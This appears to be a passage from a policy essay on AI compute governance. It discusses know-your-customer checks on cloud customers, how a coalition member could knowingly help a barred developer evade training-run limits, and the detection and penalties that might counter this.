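Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022. Checks on AI customers should cost far less because there are fewer customers to check. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends examining a small group of large companies thoroughly instead of identifying everyone. That is sensible for frontier models, but a barred developer would have a strong reason to look like a small customer.

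### When a member state helps the outsider

All of these checks become much weaker if a member of the coalition knowingly serves an outsider. The member can register a genuine company, issue genuine identity documents and certify that the company's owners are local. It can order the data centre to accept the customer and tell its financial intelligence unit to ignore the payments. An inspector who compared the customer's papers with the official registry would find that they matched.

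Limits that apply to all users reduce the damage a colluding member can do. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would look for training runs above 10^24 FLOP in any monitored facility, whoever ordered them, so a member could not simply give an outsider permission to exceed the limit. It could still provide many smaller runs, or thousands of chips for inference. The outsider could use that inference for AI research, and an inspector who saw the work might find nothing forbidden except the user's identity.

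To find out who is really using the chips, other members would need sources that the host doesn't control. They could watch where the data centre's traffic goes, question engineers who have left the country, or learn from their own intelligence services that the outsider has a model it apparently could not have trained at home. Such evidence sometimes has an explanation that doesn't implicate the host. For example, an outsider's unexpectedly good model might come from better algorithms, smuggled chips or stolen weights.

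Even when it is certain that an outsider used a member's chips, the member can say that a front company deceived it. The coalition could hold each member responsible for any outsider who uses its chips, whether or not the member knew, so that nobody has to prove intent. The member would have to cut off the customer, open its records and accept closer inspection, with heavier penalties for repeat violations. This would encourage members to check customers properly, though some would probably refuse all foreign customers.

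Penalties would also depend on which member had broken the rules. The United States can threaten Malaysia or Thailand with the loss of chips. But if the United States or China were helping an outsider, it could use its veto under the draft agreement. The other could then do little through the coalition except publish its evidence and threaten to leave.
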